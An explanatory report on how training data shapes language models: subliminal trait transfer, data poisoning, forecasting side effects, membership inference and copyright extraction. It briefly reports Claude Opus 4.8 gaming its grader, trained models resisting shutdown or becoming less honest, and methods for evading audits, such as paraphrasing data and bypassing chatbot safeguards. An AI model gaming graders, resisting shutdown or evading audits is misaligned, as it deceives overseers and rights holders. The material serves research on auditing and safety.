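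The team read the data and asked a language model to search it for hidden references to the traits, but neither method reliably found any. Putting the number lists in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, had no effect on its favourite animal. Students also did not reliably pick up traits from teachers built on a different model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, but an OpenAI developer has said that the two started from the same weights. A hidden message about owls should have affected any model that could read it, so the signal probably consists of statistical patterns that affect only models closely related to the teacher.

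Text with a clear meaning can carry such a signal too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a strong preference for a particular animal to paraphrase passages without changing their meaning. Students trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal, even when the passages expressed dislike of it, which a reader would expect to have the opposite effect.

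Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why imitation can have this effect. Suppose a model has two weights, and acquiring a trait changed the teacher's weights by 3 and 1. Suppose also that the model's output on the number task is the first weight plus twice the second. The teacher's output is then 3 + (2 × 1) = 5 higher than the student's. Training closes the gap by moving each of the student's weights in proportion to its effect on the output, so by 1 and 2 times some small step. To see whether the student is following the teacher, multiply the matching changes and add them:

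(3 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 5

The result is positive, so the student has moved partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. If the teacher's output had been lower than the student's, the student would have moved the other way and the result would still have been positive. The result is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the number task. The argument requires both models to start from the same weights, because otherwise the gap between their outputs would also reflect every other difference between them.

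The theorem covers one very small step of training, so it explains why a trait can transfer but not how strongly it will. The effect was less consistent in open-weight models, where preferences for some animals did not transfer at all. A favourite animal is also a much simpler trait than most of those safety researchers worry about.

### A single direction, or an artefact of cheap training?

Later researchers have asked what the student actually learns. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to the activations can push the model towards a particular behaviour. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, calculated such a vector for each teacher:

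teacher's vector = (average activations with the instruction to love an animal) − (average activations with a neutral instruction)

Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in much the same direction. When the team removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the lists of numbers, students trained on those lists learned almost none of the trait. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the effect.

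The vectors also helped predict which traits would pass to the student. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added that animal's vector to an untrained model and recorded how often the model then favoured the animal. That rate correlated at 0.75 with how often a trained student favoured it. Four of the vectors, including those for raccoons and frogs, had no effect on the untrained model, and no student learned those preferences. An auditor could make this prediction without training a student, but would need to know the trait and have access to the teacher.

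In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that subliminal learning is general. LoRA, the low-compute kind of fine-tuning that the zkLoRA system verifies, adds a small correction to the original weights. The correction to a table of weights is the product of two narrow tables, whose width is called the rank. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

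They found that a preference passed on best at a middling rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B students whose teacher loved wolves. All of them trained with Qwen's usual system prompt, and an untrained model named the wolf 8.9% of the time:

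| LoRA rank | Tested with Qwen's usual prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 16.8% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 18.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 19.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 15.5% |

When Nief and colleagues switched off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect vanished. But they also used a higher LoRA rank to transmit animal preferences that Cloud's team had failed to transmit in the same model.

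Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, provide evidence against the strict version of the LoRA claim. They trained all of their students' weights and still measured preferences transferring. A LessWrong reply cited in *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also disputes the claim, arguing that subliminal learning happens at every rank with the right learning rate and enough data.

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Blank and colleagues also saw traits pass on only under LoRA, but the vector itself still passed on, weakly and inconsistently, when they trained all the weights. Kim and Choi measured how strongly a student favoured one name over another, whereas Nief and colleagues counted how often it named the animal in a free answer. A weak internal shift could show up in the first measure but not the second, which would reconcile the results, but nobody has yet compared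 the two measures on the same students. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the strongest results, on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano, depend on LoRA.

Even if the LoRA explanation were right, it would not reassure an auditor much, because many developers use LoRA. The dependence on the system prompt could also mislead a tester. Anyone who tested the rank-32 wolf student with ChatGPT's prompt would have seen only a modest preference.

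### Filtering and detecting a hidden trait

Cloud and colleagues warned in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that filtering might be unable to stop the transmission even in principle. Kim and Choi tested filtering by forbidding a teacher to use whatever gave its trait away. A teacher that loved slugs wrote 8 as the second digit of a number slightly more often than a neutral one did. When Kim and Choi banned that, the teacher began to overuse 3 as the last digit, and when they banned that too, it overused 8 as the last digit. A new habit of this kind appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of trait and format, but never in 24 runs with neutral teachers. When they banned digits altogether, a teacher that loved snails wrote "Snail".

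The widest ban did, however, cut the transfer to students to about a quarter of its original level, although the numbers written by teachers with different favourites remained 81% as distinguishable as before. Replacing the activity of a small group of components inside the teacher halved the transfer, and the teacher still wrote ordinary numbers. Both remedies require control of the teacher, so someone who has only the finished dataset cannot use them.

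Most methods for preventing subliminal learning also require the developer to know which trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this requirement in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. They have one teacher generate several datasets for different tasks, train a copy of the same model on each, and compare how the weights change. The changes from learning skills should vary from task to task, but a hidden trait should change the weights in nearly the same way every time.

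Suppose three datasets move a model by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 10 and 6 in the direction of a skill. The average for the skill is six times as large, so the average alone would point mostly to the skill. The method therefore divides each average by its variance, which measures how much the values differ:

| Direction | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|
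| Trait | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Skill | 6 | 10.7 | 0.56 |

The method needs several datasets from the same teacher to find a direction of change in which a trait can stand out. The tester exaggerates the model's change in that direction and watches what the model does. In the team's experiments, where the trait was a favourite animal, the exaggerated models mentioned that animal in answers to unrelated questions. The method always finds some direction, so a person has to judge whether it represents a trait or just a common skill.

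*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that when a steering vector gave the teacher its bias, the gradients from training on the data were correlated with that vector. An auditor might also be able to look for such a pattern before training is complete. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's favourite colour can turn into a preference for a similar colour in the student, which complicates the search. All these methods use a model's weights or activations, and none relies on a person reading the text.

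### Looking for 250 documents

Some harmful data would be recognisable to a reader who came across it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model during pretraining. About 250 were enough for every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, according to two of the researchers, Davies and Gal (2025). The Decoder reports that the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. Today's leading models are much larger, and the number of documents needed may not stay constant at that scale.

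A constant number is bad news for auditors. If an attacker had to control 0.1% of a corpus, reading 3,000 random documents would give a 95% chance of meeting at least one of the attacker's, however large the corpus was. With 250 planted documents among 100 million, each random document has a chance of 0.0000025 of being one of them. The chance of missing them all after reading *n* documents is:

(1 − 0.0000025)^*n*

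This falls to 5% when *n* is about 1.2 million. Reading that many documents at one minute each would take 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. The auditor would have to read about 38 million documents from a corpus of 3.2 billion, the size of the one used to train OLMo 2 32B.

The auditor must also recognise a planted document on reading it. Recognising one would be enough if the planted documents shared a distinctive phrase, because the auditor could then search the corpus for the others. Software can read every document, but it makes mistakes. If a program caught all 250 planted documents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, people would have to sort through about 100,000 false alarms, or 400 for every planted document.

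### Forecasting side effects

Researchers used to know of only dozens of examples of surprising training data, too few to measure how well people predict such effects. Ye and colleagues therefore built a system to find more. It generated small sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers, trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on each, and checked whether the model had picked up one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. It searched for datasets that looked natural and whose effects other AI models failed to predict. It found 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. One contained everyday questions with no apparent connection to distress, yet the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

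The team then asked machine-learning researchers to predict what 64 of these datasets would do. For each dataset they read, participants saw ten examples, could open all the others, and chose one of the eight behaviours. After dropping four people who had failed an attention check, the team had 168 predictions from 21 participants. Many datasets caused more than one behaviour, so Ye and colleagues scored the answers in two ways:

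| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| The behaviour the search was aiming for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The researchers did only a little better than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did much better, but its 86% score somewhat overstates its ability, because when it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which happened to be right for 67% of the datasets. *From Data to Behavior* (2026), published nine months earlier, states that neither people nor leading AI models could effectively predict unintended effects from the data. The newer result suggests that AI models can now make such predictions to some extent, at least when they have a list of possible answers.

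The study does not establish that experts generally can't predict the effects of training data. The search favoured datasets with unexpected effects, so the study can't show how common such datasets are. Participants typically spent 2.6 minutes on each prediction, and a professional auditor would take longer. Many of the effects were small, and some did not reappear when the team repeated the training.

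Ye and colleagues trained five other models, from two families, on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets had the intended effect on all five. By contrast, subliminal learning of the kind Cloud and colleagues studied mostly stays within one model and its close relatives. Many of the side effects in Ye's collection seem to come from the data itself, so a good enough reader might learn to recognise them. But the effects that were hardest to predict were also the least consistent across models. Only 53% of the datasets that none of three AI auditors got right affected all five models, compared with 84% of those whose effects the auditors predicted correctly.

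Training data can also have unexpected effects on commercial models. Ye and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic trained on a business-skills dataset that turned out to make the model less honest. Anthropic left that part of the training out of Opus 4.8. Business skills sound harmless, so a public summary that listed them would probably not have raised concern.

### When the data gave a fair warning

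Training data often has the effect a reader would expect. The model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code wrote insecure code. Documents about AI can also have fairly predictable effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes experiments in which Tice and colleagues trained models on invented documents about AI misbehaving, and the models misbehaved more. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%.

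In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic used older Claude models to study how well safety training carries over to new situations. They trained a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, and it then almost stopped misbehaving in a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Someone who read this training data could reasonably have predicted an improvement.

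A reader might have been wrong about which data would help most, though. Training on examples that closely resembled the test, the obvious choice, raised the test score but did not improve the model's behaviour in separate audits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team warned more generally in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

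In both this case and emergent misalignment, a reader could have told roughly what the model would learn from the examples but would have misjudged how broadly it would apply the lesson. The two cases seem contradictory because in emergent misalignment a narrow lesson spread too widely. Experts who choose data face the same problem. A pharmacist can make sure that every document includes advice for patients to ask when in doubt, but can't tell from the documents whether the model will give similar advice about electrical wiring.

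Reading the data can also reveal a problem that turns out to matter less than expected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a review in which an AI model summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning, and researchers reviewed the summaries. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 tried to work out how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. This worried Anthropic because it might mean that the model prioritised appearing to succeed over succeeding. In the company's tests, however, Opus 4.8 misled users about its work less than earlier models did. The review was still useful because it showed testers what to look for.

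### A fair test of the readers

To find out how much reading helps, researchers would need datasets that nobody had chosen for their surprising effects. Developers could contribute a random selection from their real post-training data. One group of forecasters would see only a summary of each dataset, while another could read and search all of it. Domain experts and AI models would also make forecasts. Before any training, each forecaster would give the probability that the data would noticeably increase each behaviour on a long list, and could add behaviours to the list.

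The organisers would then train several models on each dataset, some with LoRA and some by adjusting all the weights, and score the forecasts:

error = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the behaviour increased and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave a behaviour a 20% chance of increasing would have a squared error of 0.64 if it increased and 0.04 if it did not. The selection should also include text written by models with known hidden traits, which would show whether subliminal learning matters in realistic training or mainly in experiments designed to produce it.

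If people with the full data forecast no better than people with a summary, access to the full data would be a poor way to predict how a model will behave, though it would still help a novelist find her books in it. If domain experts did clearly better than everyone else on their own subjects, developers would have a reason to consult them before training. If AI models did best, as they did in Ye's study, auditors could have the models read the data and spend their own time testing the behaviours the models predicted.

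## Can a finished model show what it was trained on?

People also try to work backward from a finished model to its training data. Several papers, including PTDI and one by Hallinan and colleagues, offer membership inference as evidence for copyright owners. Zhang and colleagues argue that no such test, however improved, can prove that a company trained on ordinary text, because nobody can work out how often it would give a positive result for a developer who hadn't.

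Both sides agree that training can leave traces in a model, but they disagree about whether anyone can know the error rate of a test for those traces. If the novelist takes a positive result to a judge, the company's lawyers will ask how often the test flags books the company never used.

### Telling old pages from new ones

To measure a test's error rate, researchers need some texts that the developer used for training and some that it did not. When the training data is secret, they usually have to guess which are which. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, treats Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as training texts and pages from after the start of 2023 as unused ones. The training data of a model trained between those dates could include only the older pages.

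The trouble is that old and new pages differ in other ways too. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers that sorted the texts without consulting a model at all. One looked for dates and guessed that a page was training data if it mentioned nothing later than 2022. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 52.3% of the older pages, while the best published membership test had caught 43.2%. Another classifier, which looked at the words on the page, caught 94.7%. The team tried this on eight benchmarks and beat the best published result on all of them, including these six:

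| Benchmark | Measure | Best membership test | Classifier that never saw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia event pages (WikiMIA) | Caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Book excerpts (BookMIA) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Scientific papers, all earlier ones against one later month | Caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Scientific papers, one month against the next | Caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
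| Image captions (LAION-MI) | Caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Older books (Gutenberg) | Caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

For the first set of scientific papers, the references were enough to tell which papers could be in the training data, since a paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later was almost certainly old enough. Narrowing the gap between the older and later papers to a single month helped, but the later papers were still about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a piece of code from one conference's template.

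Membership tests may still detect training, but these results show that a good score on such a benchmark is no evidence that they do, since they may only be detecting the age or topic of the text. The same doubt applies to Yin and colleagues' high score on scientific papers, because the papers not used in training were newer than those that were. A novelist checking whether a model was trained on her 2019 book could make the same mistake by comparing it with a manuscript she finished last month.

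### An error rate that nobody can measure

Zhang and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not solve the problem. The false-positive rate that matters to a court is the chance that the test would flag this novel if the company had trained the same model without it. Measuring that directly would require retraining the model many times without the novel. An outsider lacks the data and the money to do this, and often doesn't know the training procedure.

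Testers therefore estimate the false-positive rate by running the test on other texts that the developer cannot have used and counting how many it flags. If the test would flag the novel in half of all models trained without it, but would never flag the other texts, the tester would report a false-positive rate of zero when the true rate for the novel was 50%.

Choosing the comparison texts more carefully removes only some of the difficulty. A tester could compare texts published just before and just after the company stopped collecting data. But companies sometimes add later material, and a company may have last collected a particular source a year before its official cut-off, in which case none of the supposed training texts from that source were in the data. The method also can't help with a book published ten years ago.

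Zhang and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain another problem with Maini and colleagues' suggestion of comparing published work with unpublished drafts. In it, J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A developer removes every passage of the Harry Potter books from its data but keeps the encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan sites about them. A model trained on the remaining data would still assign a much higher probability to the real book than to a version about Leo Osborne, so a tester would wrongly conclude that the developer had trained on the book.

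Authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books. That evidence is weak, because a model could have learned a book's plot from other people's descriptions of it.

Given this argument, the tests' error rate is unknown, though it could be low. To measure it, researchers need a model for which they decided at random which data to include in training.

### Flipping a coin 7,814 times

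In a study of OLMo 2 1B published in October 2026, Banaei and colleagues used a coin flip to choose which document of each pair to insert during the final training stage before post-training. They used 7,814 pairs, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The two documents in a pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally predictable to the model before the insertion.

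The team compared its model with the Allen Institute's own run of that stage, whose data differed only at the 0.2% of positions where the team had inserted documents. The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents in which the inserted one appeared once and neither shared a passage of 40 words or more with the model's earlier training data.

Tests that used no reference model did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.519 for average log-likelihood, 0.527 for Min-K% and 0.559 for Min-K%++. This is what we would expect if Das and colleagues' criticism is right, because the pairs no longer differed in age, topic or difficulty. With the twin as the reference model, the AUC rose to 0.767, but the test still caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%.

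No outsider would have the twin. The closest realistic substitute is a model trained on the same data in a different order, which gave an AUC of 0.745. Training one still requires the developer's data. The AUC was 0.603 with the version of OLMo 2 from just before the final stage, which the institute had released.

Two changes improved detection considerably. One was to divide each document's score by its random error, estimated from how much the score varied from token to token. A small but steady gain over a long document then scores higher than a large, erratic one in a short post. This standardized score detected 8.8% of the documents.

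The other was to set a separate cut-off for each kind of document. Scientific papers made up most of the inserted text, which made the model better at predicting even papers it had never seen. A single cut-off had to be high enough to avoid flagging those unseen papers, so it missed many posts and Wikipedia pages. With separate cut-offs, the basic score caught 16.5% of the documents and the standardized score caught 31.4%. The basic score caught 52.0% of Stack Exchange posts, its best result, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers.

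The team added both changes after settling on its original plan, and some of the separate cut-offs are based on only a few documents. The changes need another trial before anyone relies on the exact figures. A tester would also need documents of the right kind that were not used in training to set each cut-off.

### What a positive result means

Even a known error rate does not tell the novelist how likely it is that a flagged text was in the training data. That also depends on how many of the texts under suspicion the developer used:

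share of flagged texts that were used = (used texts flagged) / (used texts flagged + unused texts flagged)

Suppose a tester examines 10,000 texts, and the developer trained on 1,000 of them. At the basic test's rates, the tester would flag 38 of those 1,000 and 90 of the other 9,000, so only 38 of the 128 flagged texts, or about 30%, would be in the training data. If the developer had trained on half of the 10,000, the tester would flag 190 texts that were in the training data and 50 that weren't, so about 79% of the flags would be right.

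The same calculation for the improved versions, all with a false-positive rate of 1%, shows how much they help:

| Version of the test | Used texts caught | Flags that are right if one text in ten was used | Flags that are right if half were used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic score, one cut-off | 3.8% | 30% | 79% |
| Standardized score, one cut-off | 8.8% | 49% | 90% |
| Basic score, separate cut-offs | 16.5% | 65% | 94% |
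| Standardized score, separate cut-offs | 31.4% | 78% | 97% |

A tester rarely knows what share of the texts the developer used, and has to estimate it roughly from other evidence. If a company's public summary names a collection that contains a novelist's books, a positive result adds to an already strong case. But if the novelist has no other reason to suspect that her books were used, a positive result is probably a false alarm.

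A negative result from the basic test is almost no evidence that a text was left out of the training data. If the developer trained on half of the texts, a text that the test did not flag still has a 49% chance of having been included.

### Many documents, many copies

The tests work much better on a collection than on a single item. Banaei and colleagues calculated that the basic score would need 13 pairs to detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standardized score would need only 7. If the reference were the model from before the final stage, the basic score would need 87 pairs, which is still practical for a newspaper or a prolific author.

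This works only if the used and unused documents are of the same kind. When the team compared 13 papers it had never inserted with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly concluded more than 99.9% of the time that the papers were in the training data. These papers got a boost of 0.042 per token from training on other papers, which was larger than the 0.023 that training on a paper itself added. This is a measured example of the Harry Potter problem, and adding more documents does not fix it. A publisher could make a very confident false accusation if its unpublished texts were a poor match for its published ones.

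Repetition makes a document easier to detect. The average effect of training grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to the 32 that the team tried. For scientific papers, the basic test's detection rate at 1% false positives rose with the number of copies:

| Copies in the training data | Papers caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

These rates are approximate because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies. They suggest that a bestseller with pirated copies all over the web would be much easier to detect than an obscure novel on one site.

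Post-training did not remove the evidence. After the team put both OLMo 2 models through the institute's full post-training, 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, partly because the effect weakened for some documents and strengthened for others. Stack Exchange posts lost most of their advantage.

A tester could also lose the signal by using a different version of the text. For some papers, the team trained the model on the LaTeX source, the code authors write to typeset a paper, and tested it on text from the PDF. The effect was only about a third as large, although the estimate is imprecise. A novelist's manuscript may differ in similar ways from the pirated copy a company downloaded.

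All of these results come from one small model at one late stage of its training. Larger models memorize more, so detection might be easier in the models that people sue over. But someone suing a company that keeps its training data secret would have a much worse reference model.

### Getting whole books out

Extraction is harder to dismiss as a coincidence. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They applied the usual 50-token test to overlapping passages from each book, but calculated the probability that the model would continue the text exactly instead of checking whether it did. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires the model to give each of the 50 tokens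 a probability of about 87% on average.

Most models had memorized very little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for a few famous ones. It had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, and it wrote out almost all of the Harry Potter book when given only the first few words. Such cases don't show up in average figures. The same model had memorized only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3.

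The next table compares the Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. It uses a stricter threshold and gives the share of each book in passages that the model would reproduce at least 1% of the time:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
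| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The developers of all three models trained them on Books3, which contains both novels. Kadrey could have extracted almost nothing to show a court, even though his book was in the training data. Failure to extract a book from a model is therefore very weak evidence that the company didn't train on it.

The team also checked for false alarms by running the same procedure on four books published after the Llama models were trained. They found no matches except copyright notices and popular quotations. With Phi-4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, one book from Books3 produced matches in only four places. These were famous quotations that the model had very likely seen elsewhere, including a passage from the King James Bible.

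Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. In tests from August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright, from four commercial models. They had to bypass safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not on Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. These are the shares of the first Harry Potter book that they recovered in a single run with each model:

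| Model | Share of the book | Cost of the extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorized more than it produced.

Most of the other attempts on copyrighted books yielded 10% or less. The method failed on all four models for one romance novel, *The Duchess War*, and for a book published too recently for any of them to have trained on it. Someone who saw only these two failures could not tell whether a model had never seen a book or had seen it without memorizing it. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, so a typical author should expect worse results. The four models are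 now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### When a match misleads

A long exact match is strong evidence that some version of the text was in the data, but not necessarily the version the claimant has in mind. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment on OLMo 2 1B, and the new model could still complete more than 60% of the deleted passages, compared with about 40% in the original experiment. When Liu's team looked up passages that their model could still complete, every one had near-copies in the data. A company could therefore remove a novel from its data and still have a model that recites parts of it, because the data includes passages quoted by reviewers and fans.

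Liu and colleagues also showed how a developer could exploit this. They took recent texts that the models could not have seen and created up to 2,000 scrambled versions of each. In one experiment, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones. Even a model with half a billion weights could write out the original after training on the scrambled versions. A dishonest developer could train on a book in this form, and a search of the training data for the book's sentences would find nothing.

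Short matches are a different problem. In September 2026, Cooper, who co-wrote both of the book-extraction studies, criticised the paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. The paper fine-tuned three leading models, gave them detailed summaries of passages from a book, and asked them to write the passages in the author's style. It reported that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. But it counted any match of five or more consecutive words, when the usual minimum is about 37, and pooled the matches from 100 attempts at each passage.

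The summaries could also have revealed the answers. Suppose the zorvadine leaflet contains the sentence "Ask a pharmacist before taking zorvadine with juice", and the summary states that patients should ask their pharmacist about juice before they take the drug zorvadine. A good model could write the original sentence without having been trained on it. The researchers discarded any five-word run that also appeared in the summary, but these two sentences don't share one.

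The paper's figures support some of this criticism. In 24 of its 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, yet no single attempt reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its passage. As a comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on invented stories. They described the results as close to zero, but the model scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. They did not try the method on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how many matches arise without memorization.

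Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. The criticism concerns the headline percentages, and it became public because people considering lawsuits had started asking whether they could use the paper as evidence.

### Rewriting the evidence

A developer that expects a lawsuit could paraphrase its data before training. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, had AI models rewrite texts from five sources, keeping the meaning but changing as much of the wording as possible. They fine-tuned a different model, Llama 3.2 3B, on either the originals or the paraphrases, then ran membership tests using the originals.

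The strongest test, which compares the model with a reference model, had an AUC of 0.903 on Wikipedia articles when the model was trained on the originals and 0.752 when it was trained on the paraphrases. The AUC fell to 0.572 when the team also removed names, numbers and dates. On general web pages, paraphrasing cut the share of texts detected at a 1% false positive rate from 18.5% to 3.4%. The models trained on paraphrases answered questions about the material at least as well as those trained on the originals, so a developer would lose little by paraphrasing.

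Those models were fine-tuned with LoRA. When the team trained all the weights, the tests still had AUCs of about 0.7 to 0.8 on paraphrased data. Fine-tuning also repeated the texts three times, whereas pretraining usually goes through most documents once, so the signal from pretraining would probably be weaker to begin with. Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership tests alone are not enough to settle a copyright dispute.

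A company that paraphrased a novel would still have had to obtain a copy and feed it to another model. That may leave files, invoices and emails, which a court can order the company to produce.

### What courts have done

By January 2026, two American courts had ruled on training language models with books. Both held that it can be fair use, which allows some uses of a work without permission, within limits. Ertan and colleagues point out that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and the company's admissions, and considered no technical analysis of the model. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the court ruled for Meta. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judgments noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works.

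Better tests might not have helped Kadrey, because the models had memorized so little of *Sandman Slim*, but they could help the copyright owners of a few very famous books. Cooper and colleagues add that it is harder for one lawsuit to represent all authors when a model may contain most of one plaintiff's book and almost none of another's.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by a music-rights organisation, a German court found that both a model's outputs and the memorized text in its weights can be infringing copies. Simple prompts had been enough to extract the text. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026. If American courts took the same view, they could in principle order a company to destroy a model, as they have ordered the destruction of pirated DVDs.

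None of these rulings depended on a membership test. An American court would first have to decide whether to admit one as evidence, which under a 1993 Supreme Court decision depends on whether the method is reliable. Zhang and colleagues' objection would then matter in practice, because the other side could ask for the test's error rate. Lawyers may find it easier to demand the company's records, as the copyright owners did in the dispute over Meta's nine magazine issues.

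### Coin flips inside a commercial model

For a particular old novel, a court-ordered search of the training corpus would provide better evidence than any membership test, if the company hands over the whole corpus and the search recognises near-copies. For new work, an author can plant a random marker. Zhang and colleagues also suggest a watermark, for which software uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on the text picks up the same slight preference, which researchers have detected when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. But no single author supplies 5% of a modern corpus, few novelists would let software choose their words, and paraphrasing can remove a watermark.

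The wider dispute is whether membership tests have acceptable error rates on the large models that people sue over. A developer could help settle it by letting an independent body control a tiny part of its next training run. Writers and publishers would supply pairs of similar unpublished texts, and a coin flip would decide which text in each pair to include. Some would go in once, some eight times and some only as paraphrases. The independent body would also add reviews and plot summaries of some excluded texts, to find out whether the tests wrongly identify those texts as training data.

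Testers would then get the same access to the finished model as a claimant in a lawsuit, and they would submit their accusations before anyone revealed the coin flips. The trial would need many excluded texts, because with 100, a false-positive rate of 1% is a single mistake. With 10,000, a test whose true rate was 1% would normally produce a measured rate between 0.8% and 1.2%.

If the tests stayed near their stated error rates on models from several developers, even for widely reviewed books that were excluded from training, courts would have a reasonable basis for admitting them. Zhang and colleagues could still object that the error rate for a particular novel was unknown, but a judge might give that objection less weight. If the tests often flagged those excluded books, courts would have good reason to reject the tests for any book the public had discussed.

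## Does disclosure make the public and experts trust a model more?

Most people who use a model will never search its corpus or run a membership test on it. If they think about its training data at all, they will probably rely on a description they are given. Experiments suggest that such descriptions change how much people trust a system. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how good the system is, so it helps to separate three possible outcomes: people may trust a model more, match their trust more closely to its reliability, or become better able to hold its developer to account.

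### More trust and better trust

Suppose a hospital has two programs that recommend drug doses. One is right 95% of the time and the other 70%. The pharmacists can't tell which is better, so they follow each program's advice 80% of the time and otherwise work out the dose themselves. Then the hospital gives them a description of each program's training data. This table compares two invented outcomes, assuming that each program makes 100 recommendations and that the pharmacists can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones:

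| | Better program followed | Worse program followed | Wrong doses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 80% | 80% | 28 |
| Reassuring description | 95% | 95% | 33 |
| Informative description | 95% | 40% | 17 |

Pharmacists trust the system most when given the reassuring description, but they also follow the most wrong doses. The informative description lowers average trust from 80% to about 68%, and pharmacists follow far fewer wrong doses. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is.

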